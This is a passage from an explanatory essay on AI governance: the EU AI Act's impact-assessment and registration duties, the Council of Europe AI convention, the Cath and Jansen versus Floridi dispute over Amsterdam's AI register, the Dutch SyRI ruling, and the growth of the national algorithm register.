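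The postponed rules include a compulsory version of the impact assessment that the tutorial recommended. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires public bodies, and private companies providing public services, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy most kinds of high-risk AI. A police force would have to do this for facial recognition, but the company that sold it the software would not, although it has other duties as the developer. The article also covers private firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness, so from December 2027 the bank that refused the woman a loan would have to assess the effect on people like her before using its program.

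The Council of Europe's convention on AI reaches further geographically, but is not in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and the EU does not count towards those three.

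Once in force, the Council of Europe's AI convention will oblige states to deal with AI's risks to human rights throughout a system's life. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) lists duties to monitor and document risks and, "where appropriate", to consider the views of people whose rights are at stake. The convention also has a chapter on remedies. But Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the negotiation documents and found that the negotiators had lowered the level of protection.

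The convention's weak point is its coverage of companies. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2024) applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. This covers the police force in the tutorial's example, and perhaps the company if it runs the system for them. States can choose how to address the rest of the private sector. Norway has promised to apply the convention's principles and obligations, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on the AI Act, so the convention may add little to the existing rules for companies there. The EU's declaration is also limited to AI that companies sell, supply or use within the EU. A European company that sold facial recognition only to police in Hong Kong would seem to fall outside it.

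The convention also would not do much about the business model that Cath wanted regulators to examine. The Council of Europe notes in its explanatory report that the treaty "does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects" of AI.

### What has Cath said since?

Cath's public statements since 2023 have focused more on cloud infrastructure than on AI legislation. The clearest link to AI legislation is a panel she moderated in May 2025 at CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, when she was ARTICLE 19's head of digital. The description in CPDP's *A Stress Test for the EU's Digital Rule Book* raises concern that Europe was putting competitiveness ahead of human rights. It also reports criticism of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI as "little more than window-dressing", and raises the question of what dependence on cloud companies means for oversight of AI.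 That question is very close to Cath's own research, but the description is unsigned and ARTICLE 19 organised the panel, so it is better evidence of the organisation's views than of hers.

ARTICLE 19 disputed the claim that regulation stifles innovation and worried that the EU would enforce the AI Act weakly (*In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights*). Anna Oosterlinck, a senior adviser, told a UN consultation in March 2026 that AI based on human rights "by design" was a collective priority (ARTICLE 19, *Informal Stakeholder Consultation On the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). Cath may well agree, but under her own name she has been less confident about what regulation can achieve. In their 2025 article on the Amazon outage, she and Le doubted that it would be enough to reduce the power of the cloud companies, on which much of AI now runs.

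## What does the dispute over Amsterdam's AI register show?

In 2017 Cath, Floridi and their co-authors wanted elected governments to take the lead on AI. On 28 September 2020 two city governments, Amsterdam and Helsinki, took a step of that kind by launching AI registers, public databases in which an authority describes algorithms it uses. The cities promised to explain what each system did, which data its developers had used, how the city had checked it for bias and how staff worked with it. Residents could see who was responsible for a system and send feedback. Cath and Floridi disagreed in print about the registers.

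Helsinki's register started with five entries, mostly chatbots for city services, and Amsterdam's started with three. One of Amsterdam's systems checked parked cars. Another picked out keywords in complaints about public space to send each one to the right department. The third estimated the likelihood that someone was illegally letting a home to tourists.

### Floridi's case for the registers

Within a month, Floridi praised the project in an editorial letter. He was glad to see two cities present AI as ordinary digital technology, with a human in charge, after much talk of superintelligence and nasty robots. In his view, a city could treat AI as a utility, like water or gas, and use it openly to run services more efficiently. He also welcomed the cities' decision to apply existing standards of good urban government instead of writing another list of principles. Cath had her own doubts about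 such lists, but she did not share his enthusiasm for the project.

The cities planned to list all their AI services eventually, and Floridi hoped that others would join them and share what worked. He acknowledged that openness might not be enough to earn trust. He wrote that residents' feedback had to have consequences and that residents should help design a service before the city adopts it. He also claimed that the registers would do some good even if nobody read them, because officials who know that someone may be watching will think harder about what they do with AI.

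### What the list left out

Cath and Fieke Jansen, a researcher at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, replied in *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021), which the philosophy journal *Techné* published in 2022. They called the registers a laudable first step but thought Floridi's praise premature. City departments chose what to register, and neither city had listed any system for policing or welfare, where the use of algorithms has often led to discrimination. Amsterdam also took two entries off its register's homepage during 2021, and Cath and Jansen could not establish why. The page for one of them, an experiment with cameras that checked whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic, was still online.

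The register covered only the city's own systems. It described Amsterdam's distance-monitoring cameras, for example, but not the facial recognition that the police had been testing in the same places. It also left out the scanning cars that private companies drove around the city. Cath and Jansen concluded that the register would probably widen the gap between what the government knows and what residents know. That goes too far, since publishing a partial list doesn't reduce what residents already know. It could still mislead anyone who assumes that the list is complete.

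Even a complete register would not make the city accountable for its decisions. Cath and Jansen pointed out that somebody has to read the entries, spot a problem and force a response, and that this work usually falls to a few overstretched experts, campaigners and journalists. If the holiday-rental algorithm wrongly flags a woman whose only guest was her sister, she might learn from the register that the algorithm exists and whom to email, but she gains no power to make the city correct its mistake.

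Cath and Jansen also worried that a list of parking checks and chatbots might lead readers to think that government AI is harmless and bound to spread, so that the only question left is how to document it. They accused Floridi of treating Dutch critics as people afraid of the Terminator, when those critics were objecting to things the state had actually done. The holiday-rental entry fits poorly with their claim that the list makes government AI look harmless, because it described a system that scores people for suspected rule-breaking.

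Cath and Jansen's most basic objection was that a register comes after the decision to use AI, so nobody has to ask whether the city needs the system at all. Their own answer was that AI is "rarely the right means to deliver public services". The article does not support so broad a claim. Its main examples are systems for catching welfare fraud, and readers can infer little from these about software that sends a complaint about a broken street light to the right office. Cath and Jansen drew on fieldwork in the Netherlands, but they report very little of it beyond saying that Amsterdam's staff were aware of the register's limits.

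### Ethics theater

Cath and Jansen criticized Floridi's letter as "ethics theater". They modelled the term on "security theater", which refers to visible measures that make people feel safe but provide little or no protection, such as a guard glancing into bags at the front of a stadium while the back gate stands open. In ethics theater, people praise a visible but limited safeguard and ignore its context and the power behind it. Here the safeguard is the register, and the police and welfare systems missing from it correspond to the open gate.

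Cath and Jansen used "ethics theater" mainly to criticise the praise for Amsterdam's register, whereas a charge of ethics washing targets the organisation itself. They credited the city's staff with being honest about the register. An honest city with a useful register can therefore still become the subject of ethics theater if commentators treat a small improvement as a solution.

It is less clear whether Floridi deserved the label. He did ignore Dutch politics, and he drew large conclusions from eight entries. But he had written that transparency might be insufficient without accountability, a concession that Cath and Jansen mention only briefly. He had also written that "part of the value" of the project seemed to lie in recognising AI as a utility, but their preprint quotes him as saying that "the value of the project" did. Floridi does not seem to have published a reply.

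### Could a register have stopped SyRI?

The best test of the disagreement is SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), a Dutch welfare fraud system that The Hague District Court ruled on seven months before the registers opened. According to the judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Minister of Social Affairs combined government files on people's work, taxes, property, housing and much else at the request of bodies such as city councils and the tax administration. The government had used SyRI only in what it regarded as problem districts.

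A risk model then gave points for warning signs. The government kept the list of signs secret, but when it proposed the law it gave a few examples, such as a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles within a short time. If the points passed a threshold and an analyst did not dismiss the match as a false alarm, the minister could issue a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating. The ministry could keep the report for two years and had no duty to tell the person about it.

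A coalition of civil society groups sued, with support from a trade union and the UN's expert on extreme poverty. The court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. It accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify such an instrument, but found the use of SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". It also objected that no independent body checked beforehand whether a project's intrusion into private life was necessary. It therefore declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect.

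Cath and Jansen write that the claimants successfully argued that SyRI was "stacked against the poor". The court was more cautious, seeing a risk that the model would pick people out because of low social status or an immigrant background. It said it could not judge whether the safeguards dealt with that risk because the model was secret.

Dutch law already required something like a register entry. The government had to announce every SyRI project in its official gazette, and people could ask whether the ministry held a risk report on them. The Hague District Court did not think this was enough, since few people would know they had a reason to ask. An entry like Amsterdam's would have been more informative than a gazette notice, and might have brought critics to SyRI sooner. However, the government would presumably have left out the warning signs, since it refused to reveal them even to the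 court, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour. No entry, however detailed, could have removed the government's legal authority to run the system.

The lawsuit had limits too. By the time of the ruling, SyRI had been law for six years, and the case had taken almost two. The court rejected the claimants' demand to see the risk models, so they won without finding out how SyRI scored people. It also held that risk profiling is not unlawful in itself, which left the government free to try again with better safeguards. Cath and Jansen ask whether the state should use such systems at all, a question the court largely left to the legislature.

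The ruling also gives Floridi some support, because secrecy was SyRI's main legal defect. The court reasoned that people can hardly defend themselves against a risk report if they cannot find out how the government produced it.

The childcare benefits scandal makes it harder to treat human rights law as the answer. The Dutch tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Netherlands was bound by the European Convention on Human Rights throughout. These families had, on paper, the same right that was used to defeat SyRI in court, but it did not prevent the harm. A court can act only after someone with enough knowledge and means brings a case, and by then the damage may be enormous. Amsterdam's register would not have helped either, because it did not cover the national tax office. A national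 register might have helped if the tax office had been required to describe its systems before using them and an outside body had been able to stop them.

### From eight entries to 1,300

The Netherlands now has a national register, though the tax office's obligation is still incomplete. More than 500 public bodies had published over 1,300 algorithms in it by April 2026, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on a Dutch government website. Amsterdam merged its register into the national one in January 2025. The Dutch government says in *About the Algorithm Register* that it will make transparency about algorithms a legal obligation.

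Cath and Jansen thought the most sensitive systems were unlikely ever to appear in the registers. That now looks too pessimistic for welfare. *The map is not the territory* (2025) reports that Rotterdam's register includes Avola, a program that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. But Avola applies written legal rules to a claim, whereas SyRI searched neighbourhoods for suspects. Rotterdam's auditors also found it unclear whom the register was meant to inform, since its entries were too technical for most citizens and not detailed enough for experts.

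The most direct evidence on Dutch registers comes from interviews. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people and analysed 33 policy documents. The interviewees came from public organisations that fill in registers, and from oversight authorities and watchdog groups that might use them. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023), an earlier presentation of the study, covered 20 interviews, 14 of them with oversight authorities and watchdogs, for whom transparency is supposed to be useful.

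Nieuwenhuizen found that public organisations disclose information selectively and that neither the watchdogs nor the oversight authorities currently find the registers useful. This supports Cath and Jansen's arguments that the gaps are not random and that publishing information does not by itself produce accountability. It also supports Floridi on the claim they found least credible, because registers may discipline the organisations that fill them in even though outsiders make little use of them. Nieuwenhuizen concludes that registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise".

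The effect probably depends less on being watched than Floridi imagined. An official who has to describe an algorithm must first find out that the agency uses it, what it does and whether anyone has checked it. The Dutch competition and consumer regulator told Digital Government that the national register had prompted it to update its internal list of algorithms and ask whether they were up to standard. It also said it could not fully disclose all of them because this might undermine its supervision of companies.

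None of this evidence shows how large the disciplining effect is. Nieuwenhuizen calls the effect potential, and officials have an obvious reason to describe their paperwork as worthwhile. A count of the algorithms that agencies changed or abandoned while preparing an entry would be better evidence. It would also help to settle whether anyone asks Cath and Jansen's basic question. Amsterdam says its quality procedure for digital systems always begins with whether the city should want the system at all, but the Digital Government article gives no example of a system that the city rejected at that stage.

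### A duty to register

Under the EU's AI Act, most developers of high-risk systems must register them in an EU database before putting them on the market, and public authorities must register their use of such systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. Developers must also register a system in one of the Act's listed fields if they decide it is not high-risk. Lawmakers shortened the entry for these systems in 2026 but kept the requirement, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes as crucial for public accountability. Anyone will be able to search most of the database, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*.

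This removes the weakness that Cath and Jansen complained about most, that authorities could decide what to list. But it also makes something else they complained about part of the law, by putting high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a closed section with shorter entries, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. That is better than no record, because a regulator can at least see that the system exists. But residents cannot use the database to find out whether the police are using facial recognition in their neighbourhood.

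The Commission will not open the database until the second half of 2027, Henning (2026) reported in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*. The duty to register has nevertheless formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, because lawmakers did not postpone it along with the other high-risk rules. They did postpone the section that defines which systems are high-risk, according to *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, so until December 2027 an agency could argue that it has nothing to register.
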